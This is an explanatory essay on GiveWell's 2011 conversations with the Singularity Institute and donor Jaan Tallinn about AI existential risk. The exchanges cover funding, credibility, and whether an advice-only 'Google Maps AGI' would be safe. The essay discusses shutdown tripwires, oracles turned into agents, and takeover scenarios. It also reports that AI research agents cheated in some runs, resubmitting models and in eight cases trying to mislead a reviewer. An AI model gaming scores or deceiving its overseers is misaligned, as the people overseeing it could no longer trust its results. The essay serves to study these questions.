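# GiveWell's 2011 conversations with Jaan Tallinn and the Singularity Institute about existential risk

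## GiveWell, the Singularity Institute and the February 2011 staff interview

In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell published two records of conversations about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small Californian nonprofit that studied the dangers of machines smarter than people. One is a set of notes by Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, from his February interview with Jasen Murray and others at SIAI. The other, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), covers a phone call on 10 May and follow-up emails, in which Karnofsky argued with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to SIAI. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and had his own doubts.

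Only the emails are verbatim. Karnofsky wrote up the staff interview from his notes, and SIAI staff then corrected it. The record of the phone call is a paraphrase that he and Tallinn both edited. Quotations from the interview or the call may therefore not match what the speakers said.

People still read the records partly because of what the participants did later. Tallinn co-founded two more organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell. Its 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on whether a philanthropist could usefully work on the problem, lists both conversations as background. SIAI changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The disagreement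 is also unusual because Karnofsky accepted that AI could be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, but still would not recommend a charity that existed to prevent it.

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities whose results a donor could check. In a memo for its board, GiveWell (2012) described its standard up to then as "proven cost-effective", meaning that a donor should be reasonably confident, on empirical evidence, that the gift would improve lives at a high rate per dollar. GiveWell also asks what a charity could do with extra donations, which it calls room for more funding. A charity can do excellent work and still lack room for more funding if extra donations would go unspent or pay for something that other donors would have covered.

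SIAI was a strange candidate for that kind of scrutiny. It dates from 2000, and the *Timeline of AI safety* places it in the years when the first AI safety organisations appeared, with close ties to transhumanism, the movement for using technology to outgrow human limits. SIAI worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at or above human level across all intellectual tasks. Its staff wanted the first AGI to be a "Friendly AI", one whose goals are good for humans and stay that way, and they feared that someone would build an "unfriendly" one first. An AI can be unfriendly without malice. Open Philanthropy repeats an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a factory's AI has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. SIAI had in mind a "hard takeoff", a rise to superhuman AI so fast that people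 have no time to react. In that case, the safety work has to be finished before the machine exists, which is why SIAI's supporters thought it worth funding decades early.

GiveWell took an interest in SIAI because readers had asked several times for its view of the organization. In GiveWell's short blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky mentioned these requests and wrote that he liked the people around SIAI, who thought hard about how to do the most good. He already doubted that SIAI was a strong place to give, but said he meant to learn more. GiveWell's staff were also reconsidering their own criteria. By February 2011, the month of the interview, they were considering funding individual projects as well as recommending charities.

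### What SIAI did and what it cost

The notes were public by 7 May 2011, when a post on LessWrong linked to a discussion of them. LessWrong is a rationality forum that grew out of the essays of SIAI's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The notes credit every answer to "SIAI", so readers cannot tell who in the room gave it.

Karnofsky first asked for a list of everything SIAI was doing. Much of the list had little to do with AI. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the academic literature on popular but badly understood subjects such as nutrition. Murray added in a later comment that the group would also do experiments and free promising young scientists from teaching and grant applications. Yudkowsky was turning his long series of online essays on rationality into two books. He also planned to attend a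 2011 conference on AGI at Google, hoping to meet people who might one day join a team to build a Friendly AI.

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get SIAI's ideas into academic publications. Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk, who had been reviewing the literature on AGI, were preparing material for the Google conference. Murray ran the Fellows program, which brought interesting people to live and work with the staff for a few months. By SIAI's account, the program had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows were trying to model "friendliness". They were also considering what the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilisations, implies about humanity's chances of spreading to the stars. That version of the program was due to end in March, with a summer "Rationality Bootcamp" to follow.

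The theoretical work central to SIAI's mission was on how to build a program that can rewrite its own source code and still keep its overall goal after every rewrite. An AGI that improved itself through many generations would be safe only if the last generation still had the goal its designers originally intended. SIAI's staff described this work as groundwork for a later project and did not claim to be close to building anything.

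According to the notes, SIAI spent about $500,000 a year in total. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey about $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The Fellows program cost roughly $15,000 a month, mostly for room, board and small stipends. The four salaries and the program together came to a little over $400,000 a year, which left roughly $100,000 for everything else. The Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual public conference, made a slight profit.

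Income over the previous year had been $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000, between a third and a half, came from Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. These were rough estimates, and both sides agreed to publish them as such. Willey later gave a firmer figure for 2009, gross receipts of $631,794, and expected the 2010 total to be higher.

Karnofsky then asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. According to the notes, SIAI had no "immediate plans for more funding", but the Persistent Problems Group needed money, though that group might end up outside SIAI. The staff were also considering better living and working quarters, and they liked to keep a small surplus in case a good conference or recruit turned up. A project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the right team were in place, but nobody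 gave a date for that.

This settled the question of new donors by GiveWell's usual standards, and Karnofsky took SIAI not to be asking for a recommendation. He still wanted to know what to tell existing donors. He borrowed terms from stock analysts and asked whether SIAI was a "hold" (keep giving if you give now, but don't start) or a "sell" (don't give). The notes contain no verdict, but they include a long explanation of why he leaned towards doubt.

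### The credibility argument

Karnofsky granted most of what SIAI's critics usually disputed. He agreed that unfriendly AI is an existential risk and that a Friendly AI, if someone could build it first, would do an astronomical amount of good. But his intuition was that SIAI's particular work would not help. He knew little about AI research and gave this intuition little weight, so he looked at the views of people who should know more. The famous ones mostly ignored SIAI's arguments, and the well-placed ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. Many impressive people had spoken at the Singularity Summit, but few had explicitly endorsed SIAI's mission or its ability to carry it out.

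In reply, SIAI's side named Thiel and Tallinn as supporters. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to SIAI's ideas, had found nobody, and had become a donor. They also said Google had hired a friend of the community for its AGI team. Karnofsky had known about Thiel but not about Tallinn, and said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind. This exchange led to the May phone call.

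Besides endorsements, he wanted accomplishments, and he saw little in SIAI's record that he would call "impressive", by which he meant something that many people have tried to do and few have managed. Patents, commercially viable inventions and publications would all count, though SIAI's publications were in philosophy, which he thought of doubtful relevance. He did not claim that building a Friendly AI requires any of these, but he argued that the case for SIAI depended on its having people of rare insight and rationality. He thought such people ought to be able to produce something an outsider can recognise as impressive, and that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own opinion of themselves.

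Karnofsky himself noticed a weakness in the argument. He had seen few decisive rebuttals of SIAI's arguments, but the people best placed to write one might never have looked at them. If so, their silence is equally poor evidence for and against SIAI, and Tallinn's failure to find a rebuttal is somewhat less impressive. An outsider then has to judge SIAI by its track record, which was thin.

SIAI accepted much of this and called Karnofsky's view "a fair perspective as an outsider". It was pushing to publish in academic journals, and the Persistent Problems Group was partly meant as a public demonstration of competence. It also said its record was thin because it kept changing direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had been creating a programming language called Flare that might have become well known, but he dropped it when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky said he understood but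 would still wait for the achievements.

Karnofsky and SIAI's staff held different views on patents and products. SIAI's mission was to make sure that a Friendly AI came before an unfriendly one. Publishing knowledge that helps build AGI in general could work directly against that mission, because it would also help people who give no thought to safety. Karnofsky thought that SIAI could stick to harmless applications, a suggestion he later repeated to Tallinn, and he doubted that the risk outweighed the gain in money and reputation. SIAI's staff disagreed with him but were still discussing the question among themselves.

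The worry about publication was reasonable for anyone who believed in hard takeoff, but it made SIAI nearly impossible to judge from outside, because a group hiding important results looks the same as a group that has none. Some of SIAI's own sympathisers raised this problem in *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011), the LessWrong thread on the notes. One reader, who had given only £10, wrote that secrecy left donors with "absolutely no idea what the actual effect of donation is". Another was surprised that nobody in the thread had taken up Karnofsky's main point, and summed up the replies he had received as mostly "we're working on it". The Persistent Problems Group faced the same difficulty when a reader asked how anyone could tell that the panel had done its job well.

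One commenter in that thread also gave a better defence of SIAI's vagueness about money than any in the interview. The commenter argued that research depends on people, so an organisation like SIAI needs cash on hand to hire the right person when one comes along, and can't scale up the way a health program in a poor country can. A second reader found this plausible and wanted SIAI to make the case properly, by naming what past fellows had achieved and whom it would have hired given the funds.

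Near the end of the interview, Karnofsky raised an argument he had heard from others, that SIAI deserved support even if its chance of success was infinitesimal, because the stakes were so large. He rejected this as a "Pascal's Mugging", an argument that a vast payoff justifies acting on a tiny, ungrounded probability. SIAI's representatives rejected it too, saying that others might use it on their behalf but they did not. This concession meant that SIAI was claiming a meaningful chance of success, so it needed the evidence of a capable team and a workable plan that Karnofsky had been asking about.

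### Was it an interview with SIAI?

People argued over the notes at the end of 2011, while SIAI was raising money. Its winter appeal, still on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2011), sought $100,000 by 20 January for a website redesign, new research papers and a bigger Summit in San Francisco. Louie Helm's *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* reposted the appeal on LessWrong, where a commenter advised donors to read the GiveWell interview first and wrote that SIAI's lack of immediate plans for new funding was not a good sign.

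Luke Muehlhauser, whom another commenter credits under his forum name, lukeprog, replied that Murray's answers "were problematic" and did not represent SIAI's positions well. He also called the interview old and pointed to a strategic plan and a video interview that SIAI had released since. Helm went much further, writing that calling it an interview of SIAI was "incredibly misleading" and adding in brackets that he would call it a complete lie. He said Murray had been running a student summer program, and compared the interview to quizzing a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. When another commenter objected, Helm claimed that Karnofsky had picked Murray unilaterally because both men came from New York, and guessed that no leader or board member had seen the notes before publication.

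Karnofsky replied that he had emailed Vassar to say he would be in the Bay Area and to ask whom he should meet, and Vassar had arranged a meeting with Murray. Justin Shovelain, an SIAI donor and perhaps one or two others also attended. Karnofsky sent the notes to Murray, who commented on them and asked him to check them with Willey and Vassar. He incorporated corrections from both. Helm thanked him and wrote that he had been "uninformed about all those details".

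Helm had some excuse, since he was not yet on the staff when the interview took place. In a comment under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Muehlhauser says that SIAI hired both him and Helm, its director of development, in September 2011. But Helm's charge does not hold up against Karnofsky's account. SIAI's president chose the interviewee, and the president and the chief operating officer both had the chance to remove the line about funding. Willey added a figure to the passage on finances but left that line unchanged. Tallinn, who had good reason to want SIAI to grow, told Karnofsky in May that it seemed to have enough money for what it was then doing.

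Muehlhauser's complaint that the interview was out of date is harder to dismiss. Ten months is a long time in an organisation of that size, and by December SIAI had new managers and a published list of plans. But the list was weak evidence that SIAI had room for more funding in GiveWell's sense. Its first item was the next Summit, which, as one friendly commenter pointed out, generally broke even or made a little money, so an extra donation would not decide whether it happened. The same commenter had a higher opinion of another item, a document of open research problems for outside collaborators, and offered to rewrite the appeal for free.

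Karnofsky said he would gladly have another conversation about funding and publish the notes. He also agreed that SIAI had never suited GiveWell's standard process and was a better fit for GiveWell Labs, its new and more open-ended research program. On 6 January 2012, a reader of GiveWell's blog asked whether Karnofsky's view of SIAI had changed. Karnofsky replied that SIAI's representatives now implied they had room for more funding, but had shown no interest in explaining the details to him.

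## The May 2011 phone call with Tallinn, and whether later tools would overtake SIAI's work

Tallinn was a good person to ask about SIAI because he had programmed computers for most of his life and supported SIAI without working there. Amodei speaks only twice in the edited transcript of the May call, but he questions an assumption the other two share.

Karnofsky began by asking whether SIAI had produced any papers or tools that were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He had first heard of the problem from SIAI, and the AI developers he talked to did not always know about it. He said that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told a conference in Oxford that developers should listen to Yudkowsky, even though it was annoying to admit that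 Yudkowsky was right.

That praise was for work SIAI had already done, but a new donor would be funding its future work. Tallinn wanted SIAI to work next on safety tools such as "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that an AGI would not notice and that would shut it down if it began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky thought this was a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed. Tallinn agreed that nobody could yet say what such tools were worth. But he put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a patient tries to save himself even if the timing is poor, because doing nothing is much worse.

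Karnofsky asked whether SIAI should be building tools or raising awareness. Tallinn said tools were clearly more valuable. Karnofsky replied that it was still an open question whether SIAI's team could build any at that time. Tallinn wanted the team to try, and suggested that extra money could pay for a wider search for answers.

Tallinn returned to the illness analogy when Karnofsky again suggested that SIAI produce something commercial along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software. He said he cared about the final result, and that asking SIAI for saleable by-products was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use. Karnofsky, though, mainly wanted a way to tell whether the team was any good. The analogy would be a good answer to someone who wanted SIAI to make a profit, but even a dying patient has every reason to ask whether the doctor has ever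 cured anyone. Tallinn could only vouch, as a programmer, for the team's intelligence and their grasp of the problem.

### Three views of a bomb

Amodei suggested that within a few years Google, Facebook or a similar company might find something that changed everyone's idea of what an intelligent system is. He wondered whether SIAI's work would still be relevant after that. Tallinn expected such surprises from neuroscientists and AGI startups, but Google was the only big company he expected them from. He accepted that these discoveries could make SIAI's work irrelevant, but saw a real possibility that they wouldn't. He compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb, and thought this possibility was enough to justify the work given the stakes.

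Amodei said he understood the case for caution but had doubts about the bomb. He found the concepts of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" so vague that he thought most likely neither would apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or it might look nothing like what they imagined, in which case the steps that seemed to defuse it could be the ones most likely to set it off.

In the bomb analogy, Karnofsky accepted that there was a bomb, but said that nobody on the call knew anything about bombs and that a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people who understand so little can't come up with ideas that will help the squad when it arrives, and that they should work on other important problems instead.

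Tallinn replied that intelligence is obviously explosive, since human intelligence has disrupted the whole planet in the last 100,000 years. He could not imagine people creating systems as far above them as they are above insects without the world changing completely. He concluded that the burden of proof lay with anyone who said SIAI's work could not be useful. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of the danger is no evidence that a given group knows how to reduce it, and Karnofsky had already accepted that AGI was dangerous. Tallinn's argument also doesn't address Amodei's worry that the wrong action could make things worse.

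By the end of the exchange, Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to a doubt like Amodei's. On 24 June he wrote to Tallinn that another "very strong possibility" was that they had the whole framework wrong and that their conversations would seem silly in 50 years.

After fifteen years, the objection looks about half right. SIAI was studying how a program could rewrite its own source code and keep its goal. Much of today's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, deals with particular faults in models trained on data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, studied ten such faults at Anthropic, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Fixing one fault can make another worse, so a single label of "friendly" or "unfriendly" would tell a developer little. But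 SIAI would have recognized two others on the list, power seeking and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants, and Bostrom's paperclip factory is an extreme case of much the same problem.

### Would better tools make the work moot?

Karnofsky also had an argument that applied even if SIAI's concepts were sound. In any field, he expected people working with computers to surpass unaided people before computers did so on their own. The study of intelligence is one of those fields. So by the time anyone could build an AGI, researchers would probably have much better tools for thinking about its design, and SIAI's work would be "moot", the word both men used for work that later events or better tools make irrelevant. He saw a second route to the same result, in which some person working with a computer gains control of a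 hugely powerful technology before AGI arrives. (He also raised Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, which took up most of the later emails.)

Tallinn agreed on the phone that all this was possible, but he still put a double-digit probability on a hard takeoff this century. He said that if Karnofsky's estimate was different, they should spend a day or so going through the evidence together.

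They continued by email, and on 13 June Tallinn took up the second route, asking how powerful a team could become with the help of narrow AI, meaning systems that are strong in only one domain. He thought such a team would be open to attack in every domain where its systems were incompetent. He put the probability that narrow AI would prevent AGI from ever happening at "nontrivial but significantly below 50%".

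Karnofsky replied on 15 June that the team would not have to conquer anything. He said it could simply study SIAI's questions and would very quickly find everything SIAI had found and far more. He thought this point so important that he repeated it in a separate email. In his view, anyone developing knowledge that would be useless until society could build an AGI was "almost guaranteeing" that a more efficient tool would overtake the work.

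Tallinn objected to the talk of guarantees. He wrote on 21 June that nobody could guarantee that an asteroid would not hit the Earth that afternoon, but that this did not invalidate SIAI's work. Similarly, he argued, Karnofsky could not just postulate a team that would supersede SIAI, but needed a very plausible account of how it would come about. Tallinn added that the narrow-AI developers he had met were usually unaware of the safety problem, and that those who knew of it had often learned of it through SIAI's work.

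Karnofsky replied the same day with two examples. A "philosopher AI", superhuman at philosophy but incapable of anything else, could quickly make SIAI's existing work moot. An AI specialised in psychology and social science might join a debate like theirs and show that a theory of Friendliness would have practically no effect on the people who eventually built AGI.

These examples describe useful tools, but they don't explain who would build them or apply them to the problem. Tallinn's remark about developers is stronger here than his one about the asteroid, because a philosopher AI is no help with AI safety if its owners have never heard of the subject. One reader in the LessWrong thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* (2011) combined the two positions, arguing that if a philosophy AI could outdo SIAI, then 99% of SIAI's value lay in identifying the problem, which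 it had already done. Tallinn had said something close to this at the start of the call. The argument gives SIAI a lot of credit, but it leaves donors little reason to fund more research. Another reader objected to the second route because taking over the world does not tell the winners what to do with it or protect them from fatal mistakes, so they would still need answers to SIAI's questions.

Tallinn, who saw at least a 10% chance of AGI within two decades, also asked how far away Karnofsky thought it was. Karnofsky replied that Tallinn's estimate "doesn't sound unreasonable to me" and that he didn't think it was a key disagreement. By "far" he had meant far in technology more than in time. He expected many revolutionary narrow AIs to arrive before AGI, even if AGI came within 20 years. His argument could therefore hold even if AGI came early, provided that the helpful tools came first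 and left people enough time to use them.

### The tools that arrived

Tallinn's two decades end in 2031, and his 10% now looks low, though he gave it as a minimum. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what Tallinn meant by AGI. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI caused most of the acceleration.

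Other forecasts are somewhat later. Lermen (2026) cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Even so, Tallinn was right to treat AGI within two decades as a real possibility. His double-digit estimate for disaster is much harder to check, because it can't be tested directly without AGI.

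Karnofsky was right that AI would start doing safety research before AGI existed. Earlier in 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested AI agents on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents outperformed human researchers. According to Anthropic, they recovered 97% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, after 800 cumulative hours of work that cost about $18,000.

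In August, Chen and colleagues tried a broader set of ten faults. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result the method had closed. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

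For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The test was uneven because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

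This is a good part of what Karnofsky predicted, but the agents' work could be scored because people had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and built tests for it. SIAI had no such tests for its questions about an AGI's goals. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

A philosopher AI would need to be good at that sort of research, and would at least have to recognise a promising line of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. The other models did no better than chance. Some models changed their answers considerably when the two proposals swapped places.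 They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions included a rubric that told human judges not to focus on this.

The human figure also needs careful reading, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs on which a researcher had a confident and clear preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Before the discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Experts' taste is therefore an unreliable standard, and a model that disagrees with it may sometimes be right. But these results don't make it safe to let these models choose research questions.

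Karnofsky was also wrong about the kind of AI that would help. He imagined specialised systems, and a specialised philosopher would be fairly safe to consult because it could do nothing else. The agents in these studies run on general models, which also write software and do office work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling one of the latest models "almost" AGI. So these AI helpers have much the same safety problems as the systems they are supposed to make safe. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model for another chance at a higher score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans.

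In another experiment, the same researchers had one Claude model, Sonnet 5, create training data to align an early version of a slightly more capable one, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model came close to the released model on the ten faults. This work is useful, and it also raises SIAI's old question of whether good goals carry over from one generation of AI to the next, since each model now helps shape its successor.

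General helpers also shorten the period that Karnofsky's argument assumed, in which people have powerful tools but not yet AGI. Lifland and colleagues think this period may last only a year or two and that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher when it comes. Anyone who expected so short a period would have had good reason to start early, as Tallinn wanted, but not necessarily to fund SIAI.

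SIAI's successor, MIRI, eventually moved away from technical research, but not because better tools had taken over. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) said its goal was still to make it likelier that the long-term future goes well, but that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research from then on. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, explained that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time. MIRI still supported some technical work, but its new top priority was broad public communication and policy change. In the 2011 call, Tallinn had ranked awareness below tools, and Karnofsky had asked whether the team could build such tools.

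## The emails of May and June 2011: would an AGI that only gives advice be safe?

On the phone, Karnofsky had asked why anyone would need to let an AGI act. If a computer could work out what the world would look like after each possible action, its builders could have it report the results and let people act. Tallinn replied that even working out an answer could be dangerous, because a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to find or check the answer. He thought side effects would be especially hard to rule out in a system that could rewrite its own source code.

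Karnofsky saw this as one more assumption in SIAI's story. On 12 May he wrote to Tallinn that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic practically overnight, without rewriting any of their own code. They ran procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. He thought computers could overtake people at prediction in the same way. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered", and they argued about it for the next six weeks.

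### Google Maps for everything

Karnofsky modelled his system on Google Maps, and he and Tallinn came to call it GMAGI, for "Google Maps AGI". On 18 May Karnofsky sketched it in a few lines of pseudocode. One function turns the user's request into a scoring rule, U. Another, the prediction function P(a, D), uses a fixed body of data D to predict the outcome of a possible action a. A loop computes U(P(a, D)) for every possible action and keeps the best one. The last line reports that action and lets the user explore its expected consequences.

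Suppose a tenant asks for the cheapest way to keep her flat at 20 degrees this winter. The program builds a scoring rule that favors cheaper plans and excludes any that would leave the flat colder. It predicts that running the old heater will cost $900, that sealing the windows first will bring the total down to $600, and that a new boiler will cost $3,000. It displays the plan to seal the windows. She remembers that her lease forbids work on the windows, adds this as a constraint and runs the program again. The program has no code for buying sealant or phoning a builder. Similarly, Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no "desire, ability or possibility of driving your car".

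He thought only the prediction function had to do more than existing people and computers could. He imagined it as the human method of prediction, copied into better hardware and given more data. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function.

### From adviser to actor

Tallinn had set out three scenarios on 13 May. In the first, the system can't predict the effects of changing its own code, so it is not much more powerful than its makers and there is no takeoff. In the second, it predicts those effects better than its developers do and makes the changes, gaining power each time. This is the hard takeoff SIAI had in mind. In the third, it could improve itself, but a protective mechanism stops it from doing so.

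Karnofsky answered the same day with a two-line program that makes a prediction and prints it. He saw nothing in it that needed restraining. Tallinn accepted this, and on 15 May he widened the third scenario to include a system that lacks any "drive" to improve itself. But he still considered the scenario unstable, because anyone could connect such a system to a trivial "master" program that requests the best action, carries it out and repeats. In the tenant's case, a few extra lines of code could place orders with her bank card. Tallinn imagined a master program that kept querying the system for data to send over the internet that would minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. A master program could also request better code and install it, which leads back to the second scenario.

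Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right about what a master program could do, but he didn't expect a reasonable person to connect one. He was more afraid of an owner who left GMAGI as it was and asked it how to take over the world. He thought such a person would have no use for Friendliness research, and that an owner with good intentions who let other people impose checks would be safe without it. Tallinn conceded that the research probably wouldn't help much once GMAGI existed, but thought it could make it more likely that someone would build a Friendly AI first.

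Tallinn's doubts about the prediction function were harder to answer. On 17 May he asked what an oracle would do with a very hard question, such as the P versus NP problem in computer science. It would have powerful parts working towards an answer and might know physics better than people do, so he asked what would stop those parts from doing harm along the way. Karnofsky replied only that this sounded like a reasonable question for someone worried that their oracle was unsafe. On 22 June Tallinn called the prediction function "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Karnofsky answered the same day that people consider the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by applying a formula to data. Tallinn's criticism still seems fair, because Karnofsky had specified what the function would return but said very little about how it would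 work that out.

Tallinn also suggested that if several groups had GMAGIs, competition would push each group to improve its machine's predictions and cut the time the machine spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner could develop superweapons and win before the others had started.

Karnofsky also did not think this owner would begin by having GMAGI improve itself. He argued that evolution had developed the human prediction algorithm through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, and that even a much more intelligent machine might be unable to improve on it without similar experience. Tallinn replied on 21 June that human cognition was recent, that evolution had built it from unsuitable materials, and that it had selected for the survival of genes, not for good thinking. He also expected developers to use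 a half-finished AGI as a programmer, much as they already used compilers to compile themselves. Karnofsky thought they would do so only in clearly safe ways, such as asking it to suggest improvements and then considering them.

### Too many ANDs

On 22 June Tallinn agreed that GMAGI was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is". To use it as an argument against SIAI's current work, he wrote, Karnofsky would have to show four things:

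1. GMAGI is overwhelmingly likely to be the first AGI.
2. People are very unlikely to use it, deliberately or by accident, to create another AGI.
3. Its prediction function has no side effects.
4. No significant part of SIAI's current work applies to it.

Karnofsky defended the first claim by arguing that nearly all existing software makes predictions and suggestions for a human partner, so others needed to explain why AGI would be different. He attributed their disagreement about the second claim to intuition. He saw no risk of the side effects described in the third, and he agreed with the fourth.

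Two days later Tallinn wrote that, as he understood it, Karnofsky saw at least a 99% chance, barring other disasters, that the first AGI would be GMAGI, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three at less than 10% on the "too many ANDs" heuristic alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing the other evidence.

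If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each must have a probability of about 99.7% for their combined probability to reach 99% (0.997³ ≈ 0.99). A combined probability of 10% requires only about 46% for each, and 90% for each gives 73%. But the conditions probably aren't independent. Developers cautious enough to build a system that only reports are also less likely to have it create one that acts, so the three conditions are more likely to hold together than multiplication suggests. Karnofsky could also prefer another charity without being 99% confident, as long as he thought SIAI's work was too unlikely to matter.

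He replied that the summary wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought narrow AI would most likely make SIAI's work moot before AGI arrived. In his view, GMAGI accounted for most of the remaining scenarios in which AGI did appear, but those were a relatively small part of the whole. He also said that any prediction can be rephrased as a long list of conditions that must all hold. He saw such a list behind the claim that SIAI's work would be useful, while Tallinn saw one behind GMAGI. Counting conditions therefore can't settle the disagreement unless each side also counts the ones its own view depends on.

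Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn differed over philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and over social-science intuitions about how people would use AI. He didn't think computer science was the problem. Tallinn saw little value in this analysis. He wrote that they had found a concrete disagreement about the probability of GMAGI, and that it was enough to explain why they valued SIAI's work differently. Much of the later criticism, though, was about whether a prediction function can be both powerful and free of side effects, which is partly a question of computer science.

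### Is an adviser already an agent?

A commenter in the July 2011 LessWrong thread *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn* argued that if the system predicts the consequences of giving each possible answer and then picks the answer with the best consequences, it is "a full-blown consequentialist agent". This objection applies to any system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. It doesn't apply to Karnofsky's pseudocode, which scores the tenant's options and displays the best one regardless of how seeing it would affect her.

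Karnofsky (2012) restated his idea as a distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out the execution if it can be separated from the calculation, which he thought was true of most or all modern software. He also argued, in a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and remain a tool.

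Yudkowsky answered for SIAI in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that the pseudocode requires checking every possible action, which no program can do. Even a route planner uses approximations and may return a good route instead of the best one. He also doubted that a faster copy of human prediction would be enough. Researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they found it by inventing new algorithms and running them on computers. A GMAGI that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, which would make it much less like a simple calculation.

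The reporting step also had problems. GMAGI might recommend a DNA sequence that cures cancer, but people might be unable to check why it works. If they then ask for plans they can understand, the program has to take the reader into account, and the 2011 objection applies. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

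Yudkowsky also rejected Karnofsky's claim about existing software. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He argued that people notice the software that gives them advice because it is the software they see. He also denied that SIAI's skills would be irrelevant to GMAGI, which Tallinn had been ready to concede if his other three conditions held.

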